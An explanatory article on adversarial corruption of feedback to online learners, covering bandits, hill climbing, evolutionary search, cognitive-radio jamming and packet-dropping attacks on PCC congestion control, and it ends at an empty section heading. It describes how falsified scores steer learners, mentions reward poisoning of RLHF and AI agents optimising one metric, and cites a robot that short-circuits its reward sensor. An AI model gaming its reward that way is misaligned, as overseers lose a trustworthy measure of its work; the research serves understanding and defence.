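# Adversarial corruption of feedback to online learning and optimisation algorithms

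## How algorithms learn from scores, and where the scores can be falsified

Many computer systems learn by trying an option, receiving a score for it, and using the score to decide what to try next. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lists uses that include recommending news articles, displaying advertisements, improving search results and allocating medical treatments. Feedback corruption is the deliberate alteration of the scores, or of other observations the system receives, while the true quality of the options stays the same. An attacker needs no access to the system's code to do this. The code still runs as designed, but on false information, so it can settle on an option worse than one it has already tried.

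Researchers call such a system a learner. It proposes an option, and something outside it evaluates the option and returns a score. The learner then updates its records or settings and proposes again. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI coding agent run this loop on the training code of a small language model. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened the training. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. The agent optimised a single metric, so anyone able to falsify that metric could have decided which changes it kept.

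### Hill climbing, evolutionary search and bandits

For example, a shop might want visitors to its website to click on a banner. It scores each display of the banner 1 for a click and 0 for none.

A hill-climbing algorithm keeps one solution at a time, the incumbent, which is the best it has accepted so far. It makes a small change, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score beats the incumbent's. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. The shop might turn the banner's button from blue to green, show the green version to 1,000 visitors and count the clicks. Hill climbing can get stuck at a solution that no single small change improves, even if a much better one exists further off. The method is still in use, sometimes under other names. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent run about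 a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. The agent had to keep each change that beat the incumbent and revert the rest. They identify this rule as greedy hill climbing, and attribute the agent's preference for small, safe changes mostly to the rule and partly to the agent itself.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It discards some of the weaker ones and replaces them with altered copies or mixtures of the stronger ones. The shop could keep twenty banners and each week swap the ten with the fewest clicks for variations on the other ten. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites some of the better programs and a fixed piece of evaluation code runs and scores each new program. The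 higher-scoring programs become the basis of the next generation.

Bandit algorithms work with a fixed list of options, called arms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives only that arm's reward. For example, the shop might have three finished banners, A, B and C, with true click rates of 10, 8 and 5 per cent. The shop does not know these rates. The gap between two arms is the difference in their true average reward, here 0.02 between A and B and 0.05 between A and C. Regret is the true reward the algorithm loses by not always choosing the best arm. Expected regret after T rounds is the sum over all arms of Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)], where Δᵢ is arm i's gap to the best arm and E[Nᵢ(T)] is the expected number of times the algorithm picks it. If the shop shows B to 500 visitors and C to 200 while it is still learning which banner is best, it loses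 500 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.05 = 20 clicks on average.

The learner has to spend some rounds on arms that look bad, because they may look bad by chance. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call this the exploration versus exploitation dilemma. A greedy learner doesn't explore and always picks the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose the shop shows each banner once, and only the visitor who saw C clicks. The averages are then 0, 0 and 1. C's average can fall but never reach 0, so the greedy learner shows C to every later visitor, even if another banner is better. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this as the reason greedy learners generally have linear regret, a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

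Epsilon-greedy is the simplest repair. With a small probability ε the learner picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average. Writing Iₜ for the arm picked in round t and mᵢ for arm i's average reward so far:

- with probability εₜ, Iₜ = an arm drawn uniformly at random
- with probability 1 − εₜ, Iₜ = the arm i with the largest mᵢ

With a constant ε of 0.1, the shop would lose about 23 clicks in every 10,000 visitors for as long as it runs the algorithm. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) therefore recommends shrinking ε over time at a suitable rate, which reduces regret to the order of log T.

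UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores without any random draws. It adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is large for arms that the learner has seldom tried. After trying every arm once, the learner picks the arm with the largest value of

mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times it has picked arm i. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, explains the bonus as the width of a one-sided confidence interval: with probability 1 − 1/t, the arm's true average lies no higher than the sum. Suppose that 1,000 visitors have come, that 500 saw A, 300 saw B and 200 saw C, and that the averages happen to match the true rates. The sums for the next round are 0.266 for A, 0.295 for B and 0.313 for C. UCB shows C, the banner with the worst average, because the shop has the least evidence about it. UCB's regret also grows only with the logarithm of T. The low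 regret of both rules depends on the averages being honest.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can corrupt feedback without tampering with the measuring system, by changing the behaviour it measures. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) uses click fraud as its leading example. A bot runs searches that bring up an advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement seems unpopular and the site shows a competitor's instead. The site counts every display correctly, but the count includes displays to a bot that will never buy anything.

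An attacker can also corrupt the sensor or the rater. Lykouris and colleagues mention competitors who write fake restaurant reviews. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds deceived supervisors and evaluation programs with bugs. It also describes a hypothetical household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and from then on receives the maximum score there. The robot example involves no attacker, but the learner faces the same problem as if there were one.

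An attacker can also alter a correct score on its way to the learner. Large systems use separate modules to pick the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. Jun and colleagues point to two weak spots, the step that joins each reward to the arm that produced it and the step that sends the joined data on for the update. An attacker at either step sees the arm and its genuine reward before deciding what to change.

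Finally, an attacker can falsify the stored log. Companies often give a new learner past records before it starts choosing actions, which is called a warm start. In the attack model of *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), the attacker reads the genuine log, knows the learner's algorithm, and adds fabricated records before deployment. Each fabricated reward must lie in the valid range, so a fabricated click can only be 0 or 1. The attacker cannot react to what the learner does later.

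In reinforcement learning, where each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next, attackers have more options. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks that replace the learner's action before it takes effect and attacks that change how the environment responds to actions. Both change what actually happens, so they go beyond feedback corruption in the strict sense.

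### What an attack costs and what the attacker sees

Attack cost is the amount of feedback an attacker falsifies, and researchers measure it in two ways. Jun and colleagues write the reward that the learner receives as rₜ = rₜ⁰ − αₜ, where rₜ⁰ is the genuine reward and αₜ the alteration, and they add up the sizes |αₜ| over all rounds. *Beyond Reward Suppression* counts the fabricated records. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Turning three five-star reviews into one-star reviews makes a total change of 12 across 3 records, while lowering a thousand scores by 0.01 each makes a total change of 10 across 1,000 records.

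The corruption budget, C, is the maximum total corruption that a defence is designed to withstand. Some papers instead limit how often the attacker can corrupt rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, gives the attacker a fixed probability of being able to replace each reward. Expected total corruption can then keep growing with the length of the run, which a fixed C does not allow.

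The damage an attacker can do with a given budget depends on timing. A weak attacker fixes the corruption before seeing the learner's current choice, and a strong attacker fixes it afterwards. Even a weak attacker may know a great deal. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker sees everything the learner did in earlier rounds and the genuine reward of every arm in the current round, and lacks only the outcome of the learner's current random draw. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) uses the strong version, in which the attacker sees the arm the learner picked and its reward, then alters the reward.

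Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the two attackers differ in how their alterations are counted. Both can plan an alteration for every arm in advance. For the strong attacker, only the alteration to the arm the learner picks counts, so the total is the sum over rounds of |cₜ(Iₜ)|, where cₜ(i) is the alteration planned for arm i in round t and Iₜ is the arm picked. For the weak attacker, the largest planned alteration counts whether or not it takes effect, so the total is the sum over rounds of maxᵢ |cₜ(i)|. Suppose the shop's algorithm shows banner A in about one round in a hundred, and the attacker plans to take 0.05 off A's score in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is 500 for the weak attacker and about 5 for the strong attacker.

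This selectivity does even more harm when the learner divides each score by the probability of having picked that arm, which corrects for how seldom it picks the arm. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, point out that a strong attacker can wait until the learner draws a rare arm before corrupting a score. If the arm had a probability of 0.01, one unit of corruption shifts the learner's estimate by 100.

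The distinction disappears when the learner uses no randomness. UCB's past scores determine its next choice, so a weak attacker who knows the algorithm and the scores can compute that choice in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the bandit problems they study, deterministic algorithms cannot benefit from facing a weak attacker, although randomised algorithms can.

### Noise, changing environments and corruption

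Scores are often wrong even without an attacker. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) mentions clicks lost to network failures and clicks misrecorded because of a browser's privacy settings. Suppose a faulty logger flips one in ten of the shop's records, from click to no click or the reverse. The recorded click rates become 18 per cent for A, 16.4 for B and 14 for C. A still leads, but the gaps shrink to four fifths of their true size, so the shop needs more visitors to tell the banners apart. Resler and Mansour prove more generally that if every record flips with the same probability p, the best achievable regret rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 for the shop. This result depends on the error rate being the same everywhere. When the rate varies at random between actions and rounds and the learner cannot observe it, the errors may not average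 out, and the paper shows that regret can grow in proportion to T.

Unlike the flipped records, corruption shifts the scores in a particular direction. Everitt and colleagues note that the observed reward may then no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true reward. If someone deletes half of A's clicks, A's recorded rate approaches 5 per cent, and a million more visitors only make the shop more confident in the wrong figure.

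A changing environment can produce exactly the same records. If A has lost its appeal because the season is over, the lower score is the true score, and a learner that moves to B is doing well. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards, so an opponent may choose them, and regret is measured on the rewards the opponent chooses. Di and Gu instead measure regret on the clean rewards, which the learner never sees directly. An algorithm built for changing rewards is therefore not automatically protected against corrupted ones.

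It is not always clear whether a score is false. Lykouris and colleagues count building work next door to a restaurant as corruption, though it involves no malice and diners that month really did have a worse evening. Whether their ratings are false depends on what the platform wants to learn. In the same paper, the learner collects the altered reward, so its regret differs slightly from regret on the true rewards. The difference is at most 2C, because the alterations total at most C for the learner and at most C for the best fixed arm, so it matters little when C is small.

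Without any limit on corruption, no learner can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing a world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and corruption makes the observed scores identical in both. A learner receives the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per round, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every learner's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible learner. A guarantee needs some assumption about the corruption, such as a budget C. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that certain situations always give true scores and that at most a fixed number of the others can give false ones.

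### Disrupting a learner and steering it

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some only want the learner to do badly, through any inferior option. Others want it to choose one particular inferior option, the target option. For bandits, Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the learner picks the target arm in T − o(T) of T rounds, so the share of rounds spent on other arms falls towards zero as T grows. They note that an attacker may also want to keep a learner away from one option, such as an important news article, and could steer most patients in a clinical trial towards a chosen treatment.

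Steering the shop to a particular banner usually requires more falsification. A rival who only wants the shop to lose clicks can hide a little over a fifth of A's clicks, so that A appears to do worse than B. The shop then moves to B and loses 2 clicks per 100 visitors. A supplier whose product appears on banner C has to push the recorded click rates of both A and B below C's 5 per cent, which means hiding more than half of A's clicks and more than three eighths of B's. The shop then moves to C and loses 5 clicks per 100 visitors.

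## Hill climbing: making a better option look worse whenever it is tried

A cognitive radio is a wireless device that changes its own settings, such as frequency, transmission power and error correction, to suit the conditions it measures. Some learn by trying combinations of settings, measuring how well the link performs, and turning the measurements into one score with a formula called the objective function. In 2008 Clancy and Goergen, in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, showed how an outsider can distort that score by transmitting interference at chosen moments. They called this an objective function attack and wrote that it applies to any learner with an objective function, most notably hill climbing and genetic algorithms.

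### Driving a radio off its secure setting

Their example scores each setting on three goals:

f = w₁P + w₂R + w₃S

P stands for low power use, R for data rate and S for security. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each goal matters to the application. The radio gets P and S directly from its settings but has to measure R over the air, so R is the only term an outsider can change.

Suppose the radio is choosing between a weaker security level s₁ and a stronger level s₂, and the link runs at rate r₂ with either. On honest measurements the stronger level wins. The attacker jams the channel whenever the radio tries s₂, which lowers the measured rate to r₁, and stays silent when the radio tries s₁. The radio then rejects the stronger level if

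w₁P + w₂r₂ + w₃s₁ > w₁P + w₂r₁ + w₃s₂

The power terms cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

r₂ − r₁ > (w₃/w₂)(s₂ − s₁)

The rate has to fall by more than the security advantage, converted into units of rate by the ratio of the weights.

For example, suppose each goal is scored from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.2 for power, 0.5 for rate and 0.3 for security. Power scores 6, rate scores 8, and the two security levels score 4 and 9. Without jamming, the weaker level totals 6.4 and the stronger 7.9. To make the stronger level look worse, the attacker must lower its rate score by more than (0.3/0.5) × 5 = 3. If jamming cuts that score from 8 to 4.9, the stronger level totals 6.35 and the radio keeps the weaker one. The jammed link still runs at about 60 per cent of its normal rate.

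Some weights also make the attack impossible. Clancy and Goergen expect a radio carrying email to weight security above speed. With weights of 0.2 for rate and 0.5 for security, the rate would have to fall by 12.5 for the attack to work, but it can fall by at most 8. A jammer could stop all of this radio's traffic and still not make it choose the weaker security level.

The jamming has to be selective, because constant jamming lowers the rate by the same amount at both security levels and so cancels out of the comparison, just as power does. This requires a strong attacker, who can recognise which level the radio is trying while the trial is still running. The radio measures the drop in rate accurately but wrongly attributes it to the security setting. Clancy and Goergen point out that people can make the same mistake. An engineer whose new link fails every time encryption is on may eventually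 decide that the encryption is faulty and run the link without it. They add that similar jamming could steer a radio away from particular frequencies, bandwidths or modulation types (ways of encoding data in a radio signal).

### Teaching a radio to jam

Their second example concerns shared frequencies. A licensed user has first claim on a channel, and an unlicensed radio may use it while the licensed user is silent. The unlicensed radio scores its behaviour with

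f = w₁T − w₂I

where T is its throughput, the data it gets across, and I is the interference it causes. The attacker jams the channel only while the licensed user is silent, with a signal that the radio's sensors do not recognise. The channel looks free, but nothing gets through. The radio learns that it can communicate only while the licensed user is transmitting, so it transmits then and becomes a jammer itself.

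Clancy and Goergen also describe a suitable jamming signal. Many radios use OFDM, which splits the data across many narrow frequencies and reserves a few for pilot tones, steady signals that help the receiver synchronise. An attacker who transmits a plain wave on the pilot frequencies prevents synchronisation, which blocks the whole link. The wave is unlikely to trigger the sensors that look for other users.

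Whether the radio starts jamming the licensed user depends on w₂, the weight its designer gave to interference. Suppose w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.5, and transmitting over the licensed user gives a throughput of 6 and interference of 8. The score is 6 − 4 = 2, so the attacker has to push throughput in the free periods below 2 to make jamming score higher. If w₂ is 1, the score is −2, which is worse than the 0 the radio gets by staying silent, so the attacker can still silence the radio but can't make it jam the licensed user.

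Clancy and Goergen analysed both attacks theoretically and reported no experiments. They thought the jamming attack "should be fairly straight-forward" with common commercial signals.

### How one false score stops a local search

A hill climber with many options may never try the best one, whereas a radio with only two security levels tries both. Suppose four options in a row have true scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a climber starts at the first and can move one place at a time. With accurate scores, it reaches the fourth option. If an attacker lowers the third score from 7 to 5.5, the climber moves to the second option, rejects the third, finds the first no better, and stops. The attacker doesn't have to falsify the fourth score because the climber never tries that option.

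A single change of 1.5 makes this learner lose 2 points in every later round, and any change over 1 would have been enough. Had the learner tried all four options, the attacker would have had to lower the 7 by more than 1 and the 8 by more than 2. In a longer row of sixteen options scoring 5 to 20, the attacker can still stop the climber at 6 with one change of just over 1, but deceiving a learner that tries every option takes changes totalling more than 105.

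The attack is easiest when the options form a single row, because only one direction leads the climber to a better option. If a radio has ten settings and can move each one up or down, every combination of settings has up to twenty neighbours, and the attacker has to lower the score of each neighbour that beats the current combination.

Restarts help the climber get past the falsified option. Suppose it starts from a random place, scores both neighbours and moves to the better one. If only the third score is false, it reaches the 8 from the third or the fourth place, so each start has an even chance of success and five starts all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. To stop this, the attacker must also lower the 8 whenever the climber scores it, and so again needs as much corruption as it would to deceive a learner that tries everything.

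Larger steps have a similar effect. A climber that can move two places jumps from the 6 to the 8, unless the attacker falsifies that score too. However, the learner needs more trials. With ten settings, allowing two to change at once adds 180 neighbours to the original twenty.

Repeated trials are less reliable, because their value depends on how many of them the attacker can reach. If the attacker can falsify every trial of the third option, averaging ten trials means ten scores must be falsified instead of one, but the outcome is the same. An attacker who can reach only one trial has to change its score by more. If the third option honestly scores 7 each time and scores cannot go below 0, one false score in eight trials can lower the average only to 6.125, which still beats the incumbent's 6. With seven trials, it can lower the average to exactly 6, and the climber keeps the incumbent.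 Using the median requires fewer trials, since one false score in three leaves the median at 7.

It also matters which options the learner retests. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searches for network conditions that make internet protocols perform badly. Scores varied from run to run, and the top-scoring candidate usually did worse on a retest because its first score was partly luck. *AdvNet* therefore retests the best 25 candidates, discards the lower half, and repeats until only a handful remain. This works well against options that look better than they are, but it offers little protection against an attacker who makes a good option look bad, since a candidate with a low enough first score is never retested.

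### Effects that end with the attack and beliefs that persist

Clancy and Goergen distinguish two kinds of radio by whether the effects of an attack outlast it. A policy radio applies fixed rules to its current measurements. If an attacker jams it whenever it switches to a faster modulation, it runs slowly for as long as the attack lasts. A learning radio also stores what it learns about its settings. After the same attack, it may permanently associate fast modulation with low data rates and keep avoiding it on a clear channel. Clancy and Goergen call the temporary effect sensory manipulation and the lasting one belief manipulation, where a belief is a stored relation between settings and results.

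Imitating a licensed user's signal can have a temporary or a lasting effect, depending on the radio being attacked. Unlicensed radios leave the channel when they detect the fake signal and return once it stops. But some radios also record when the licensed user transmits so that they can predict the next gap. If the licensed user follows a regular timetable, the attacker can add fake transmissions during the learning phase to make it look random. The radio then has no pattern to use and keeps missing the gaps after the attacker has gone.

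When a learner's beliefs last, it can go on losing after a single attack for as long as it doesn't retry the rejected option. A climber that stops at the 6 stays there. If it retried the third option every hundred rounds, it would find the 7 the first time the score wasn't falsified, so the attacker would have to falsify a score every hundred rounds. For this reason, Clancy and Goergen propose that learned beliefs should expire.

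An attacker can do similar damage by inflating the incumbent's stored score. Suppose the attacker reports the 6 as a 9 once, and the climber never measures its incumbent again. No unaltered score in the row can then beat the 9, and restarts do not help if the climber compares their results with it. Someone who can edit the scores can do this, but a jammer cannot, because interference only makes a link slower.

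Clancy and Goergen also suggest that a false belief could spread between radios, which they call a cognitive radio virus. They argue that a harmful state could plausibly make a radio behave in a way that puts its neighbours into the same state, even if the radios never exchange data. They don't identify any such state.

Later research on lasting beliefs included Clancy and Khawar's *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps* (2009), which examined the software that radios use to tell one kind of signal from another. Bahrak and Park's *Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios* (2013) analysed a radio that can check only one channel in each time slot. The radio estimates how likely each channel is to be free and updates the estimate after every attempt. The attacker jams some of the slots, which makes the radio lower its estimate for a channel that was in fact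 free.

Without an attacker, and with identical channels, the best rule for this radio is the greedy one, which always chooses the channel most likely to be free. A softmax rule also favours the channels that look better, but chooses partly at random. Bahrak and Park prove that once the attacker jams a large enough share of slots, the softmax rule beats the greedy rule whatever strategy the attacker follows, provided the designer sets the amount of randomness properly. The proof assumes that, before any attack began, the radio learned how quickly channels switch between free and busy.

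The attacker in this model also has to avoid detection. A monitor counts failed transmissions and raises an alarm when they become too frequent. If a free channel stays free in the next slot 80 per cent of the time, the expected failure rate without jamming is 20 per cent. Jamming a tenth of the slots raises this to 28 per cent, and jamming half of them raises it to 60 per cent. By Bahrak and Park's formula, the monitor needs about 21 times fewer observations to detect the heavier attack, although it jams only five times as many slots. A patient attacker therefore does better with light jamming, particularly against a learner that keeps its false beliefs. The review *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2024) still lists the objective function attack among the predominant attacks on these networks.

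### Radios that observe once and search offline

Some radios observe their surroundings once and then search for the best settings by calculation, without trying them on the air. Clancy and Goergen write that such radios are "immune to these attacks", because the radio treats what it observed as independent of the settings it is considering.

The claim holds for the security example. If the attacker jams during the single observation, the radio measures a rate of 4.9 instead of 8, and the search applies that rate to both security levels. With the weights used above, the weaker level scores 4.85 and the stronger 6.35. The stronger level still scores 1.5 higher, as it did without jamming. The attack depended on jamming one setting but not the other, which the attacker cannot do when the radio makes only one observation.

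The claim fails for any setting whose predicted result depends on what the radio observed. Suppose the radio surveys two channels whose true rates are 8 and 6. An attacker who adds noise to the better channel during the survey can lower its predicted rate to 5, and the search then picks the worse channel even though its calculations are correct. A single well-timed burst can do this, and the error lasts until the next survey. Clancy and Goergen themselves say that a radio of this kind is in theory no more than a policy radio, and that false sensor input can lead a policy radio to choose poor settings. Offline search therefore protects a radio only against interference that depends on the setting it tries. A learner that searches stored records of earlier trials has even less protection, since an attacker may have planted false records among them.

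### PCC, a rate controller that compares its own trials

Hill climbing is also used in internet traffic control. A computer sending data has to choose a rate that uses the available capacity without overloading the network, which drops packets when overloaded. The standard protocol, TCP, follows fixed rules, and its textbook version halves the sending rate when a packet goes missing. In *PCC* (Performance-oriented Congestion Control), Dong, Li and colleagues (2014) proposed that the sender instead try slightly different rates and keep whichever works better.

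PCC scores each rate x with a utility function that rewards throughput T and penalises the share of lost packets, L:

u = T · σ(L − 0.05) − x · L, where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(αy))

The factor σ stays close to 1 while losses are small and drops steeply around 5 per cent. Dong and colleagues set α to at least 100. From its current rate r, PCC then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs four short trials in two pairs. Each pair tests r(1 + ε) and r(1 − ε) in random order, with ε starting at 1 per cent.
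2. If the faster rate wins both pairs, PCC speeds up. If the slower rate wins both, it slows down.
3. If the pairs disagree, it stays at r and repeats the trials with ε one percentage point larger, up to 5 per cent.
4. After a move, it continues in the same direction in growing steps until the utility falls, then goes back one step and starts new trials.

The repeated trials are meant to deal with noise. Dong and colleagues found that these trials reduced fluctuations in the sending rate by up to 65 per cent.

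Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, describe how an attacker on the network path could defeat PCC's trials of faster and slower sending rates. The attacker cannot read encrypted traffic but can time packets and drop them. Each trial lasts about two round trips between sender and receiver, so the attacker can estimate when each one starts and ends. The attacker knows the utility function, and drops just enough packets in the faster or slower trials to hide the difference between them. PCC finds no clear winner, raises ε (the size of the rate change it tries) to its limit of 5 per cent, and keeps swinging between 5 per cent above and 5 per cent below its current rate. Randomising the order of the trials doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can see how fast the packets are coming.

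The attacker needs to drop only a few packets. On a link with spare capacity and no other losses, the two rates score equally under Dong and colleagues' formula with α at 100 when the faster trial loses about 0.7 per cent of its packets at ε = 1 per cent, or about 2.2 per cent at ε = 5 per cent. A trial on a 100 Mbit/s link with a round trip of 30 milliseconds contains about 500 full-sized packets, so the attacker drops about 4 of them at first, when ε is 1 per cent, and about 12 later, when it is 5 per cent. PCC stays undecided if its two pairs of trials disagree, so the attacker can interfere with only one pair.

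An attacker could also use the decision rule to push the rate down instead of holding it in place. If the slower rate does better in both pairs every time, PCC slows by 1 per cent per round and falls to half its speed after 69 rounds.

Meier and colleagues did not measure any of this on PCC. Their figure of ±5 per cent follows from PCC's limit on ε. The simulation in their paper is of an attack on Blink, a system that reroutes traffic around failed links.

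A 5 per cent swing is mild for a single connection, and anyone able to drop packets can do far more harm to ordinary TCP. In Dong and colleagues' tests on an emulated link, random loss of 0.1 per cent cut the throughput of CUBIC, a widely used version of TCP, to a tenth of PCC's. PCC kept over 95 per cent of the achievable throughput until losses reached 1 per cent. Meier and colleagues are more concerned about many PCC connections to the same destination. An attacker who manipulates all of them could make the total traffic rise and fall, which is hard for the operator to manage.

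They suggest that PCC could watch for packets that go missing in every faster trial or every slower one, and that it could use a smaller maximum ε. Both have drawbacks. A full link also loses more packets in the faster trials, and PCC relies on that pattern to recognise congestion. An attacker could also evade the check by interfering with only one of every two pairs of trials. Lowering the maximum ε to 1 per cent would shrink the swing to ±1 per cent, but it would also reduce the loss the attacker has to cause from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent. It could also let noise leave PCC stuck, which is why Dong and colleagues let ε grow.

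### Later measurements on congestion control

PCC has a larger weakness that needs no careful timing. In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan ran two PCC connections over an emulated 120 Mbit/s link for 60 seconds. The connection that lost 2 per cent of its packets at random got 10.3 Mbit/s, while the one with no random losses got 99.1 Mbit/s. Yet a single PCC connection with 2 per cent loss could fill the link, and two connections that both had 2 per cent loss shared it fairly.

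The damage came from the difference in loss between the two connections. A likely explanation is that the clean connection speeds up until congestion alone causes losses close to the 5 per cent that PCC tolerates. The other connection has the same congestion losses plus its own 2 per cent, so it exceeds the limit and slows down, which leaves more room for the clean one. This experiment had no attacker, but one who can drop packets could create the same conditions by discarding one in fifty from the victim's connection, without knowing when PCC runs its trials. On these figures, that would do far more damage than the oscillation attack.

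PCC Vivace, a later version that also takes delay into account, had a similar problem. Arun and colleagues ran two connections and let acknowledgements (the receiver's confirmations that data have arrived) reach one of them only at multiples of 60 milliseconds. That connection got 9.9 Mbit/s and the other got 99.4. They prove that a large class of controllers has this weakness. If a controller keeps its delay within a narrow range, and other delays on the path can vary by more than twice the width of that range, some pattern of delays will leave one connection with an arbitrarily small share of the capacity. In *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan present a newer controller that avoids the problem, and describe it as the first that provably limits such unfairness.

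*Good Learning, Bad Performance*, by Yang, Cao and colleagues, describes an attack on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a program to falsify a controller's delay readings by up to 50 per cent in either direction, again on emulated links. The share of available capacity used fell by 3 per cent for Canopy and 8 per cent for Orca, which both use machine learning, and by 10 per cent for Vegas and 15 per cent for BBR, which follow hand-written rules. The controllers did not change during these tests so, as with Clancy and Goergen's policy radios, the false readings affected their behaviour at the time but had no lasting effect.

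## Genetic and evolutionary search: false fitness reports and selection

Unlike a hill climber, an evolutionary algorithm typically uses its scores twice in each round, first to pick parents and then to pick survivors, as Dong, Wang and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026). One false report can therefore distort both choices. Offspring inherit a parent's features but not its false score, because they are scored separately.

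### One false score in a population of four

Much of the theory uses a test problem called OneMax, in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones and its fitness is the number of ones. Suppose the population consists of four ten-bit strings:

| Candidate | String | True fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11111 11100 | 8 |
| B | 01101 11011 | 7 |
| C | 11001 11001 | 6 |
| D | 00010 01001 | 3 |

In each generation, the algorithm takes the two highest scorers as parents and swaps their second halves, a step called crossover. The two children replace the two lowest scorers. With true scores, A and B become the parents. Their children are 11111 11011, which scores 9, and 01101 11100, which scores 6.

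Now suppose an attacker inflates D's score from 3 to 9. D and A become the parents, and their children score 7 and 4. These children replace B and C, whose scores were reported accurately. The best true fitness stays at 8 instead of rising to 9. The population has also lost every string with a one in the ninth position, so crossover alone can no longer produce a perfect string. A mutation, which flips a bit at random, must set that position back to one.

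If the algorithm keeps D's recorded score of 9, D remains a parent until two other candidates outscore it. If the algorithm scores the survivors again and the new scores are correct, D's score falls to 3 and D drops out in the next generation, but B does not return.

The attacker could instead deflate A's score from 8 to 2. B and C then become the parents, their children score 6 and 7, and A disappears. Rescoring the survivors cannot undo this because A is no longer among them. Deflation also requires a smaller change in this population, since pushing A below C takes just over 2 points and lifting D above B takes just over 4.

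In a larger population, inflating a bad candidate's score usually takes fewer false reports than suppressing a good candidate, because good candidates tend to have near-copies whose scores the attacker would also have to lower. Promoting a bad candidate still takes only one false report. The damage from that report depends on the selection rule. In binary tournament selection, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent. If it fills 100 parent places this way from a population of 100, a candidate with a false top score enters about two tournaments and wins both, so it gets about 2 per cent of the places. It got half the places in the population of four, and it gets the only place in an algorithm with a single parent.

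### Keeping the parent or discarding it

Two single-parent algorithms are common in the theory. Both produce λ offspring per generation by copying the parent and flipping each bit with a small probability, typically 1/n for a string of n bits. The (1+λ) algorithm keeps the parent if every offspring scores lower. The (1,λ) algorithm discards the parent and continues from the best offspring, even if that offspring scores lower.

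Suppose the strings have 100 bits, the parent scores 60, and an attacker reports an offspring with a true score of 58 as 100. A (1+λ) algorithm that stores its scores accepts this offspring and gets stuck, because replacing it would require getting all 42 remaining bits right in one step. A (1,λ) algorithm also accepts the offspring, but in the next generation it compares only the new offspring with each other, so the false score no longer has any effect. With 42 bits still wrong, improvements are easy to find, and the search recovers the two lost points within a generation or two.

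Forgetting does more damage near the optimum. Suppose λ is 20, the parent scores 98 and one offspring reaches 99. The worst of the other offspring typically scores about 95. If the attacker reports its score as 100, it becomes the next parent and the 99 is lost. By a rough calculation, a search given true scores then needs about 12 generations to return to 98 and another 7 to produce a new 99. An attacker who does this whenever an offspring reaches 99 falsifies only about one score in 400, yet the search hardly ever gets past 98.

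The learner could keep a list, outside the population, of the best candidates it has seen. But the candidate with a true score of 95 would top that list because its score was falsely recorded as 100, so the learner would have to score the saved candidates again before using one.

A (1+λ) algorithm that re-evaluates its parent every generation reacts to this attack much as (1,λ) does. The 95 wins once with its false score, then has to compete with its true one. How long a false score lasts therefore depends more on whether the algorithm keeps its parents' old scores than on whether it keeps the parents themselves.

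Re-evaluating a string doesn't help if the attacker returns the same inflated value every time, because the string then looks like a real local optimum. *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* (2025) analyses a similar problem without an attacker. For certain parameter settings, the (1,λ) algorithm reaches its target in about n ln n evaluations, while the (1+λ) algorithm needs more than order n². For 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, that means about 7,000 evaluations compared with more than a million. The paper also proves that, for most reasonable settings, this advantage is at most a factor of order n ln n.

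The (1,λ) algorithm can leave such a string only in a generation that contains no exact copy of it, because a copy would receive the same inflated score. About 37 per cent of offspring are exact copies, so about one generation in ten has no copy with five offspring, and about one in 10,000 with twenty. Having many offspring therefore slows the algorithm's escape from a consistent false score, although it protects very well against random errors.

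### How much random noise the search tolerates

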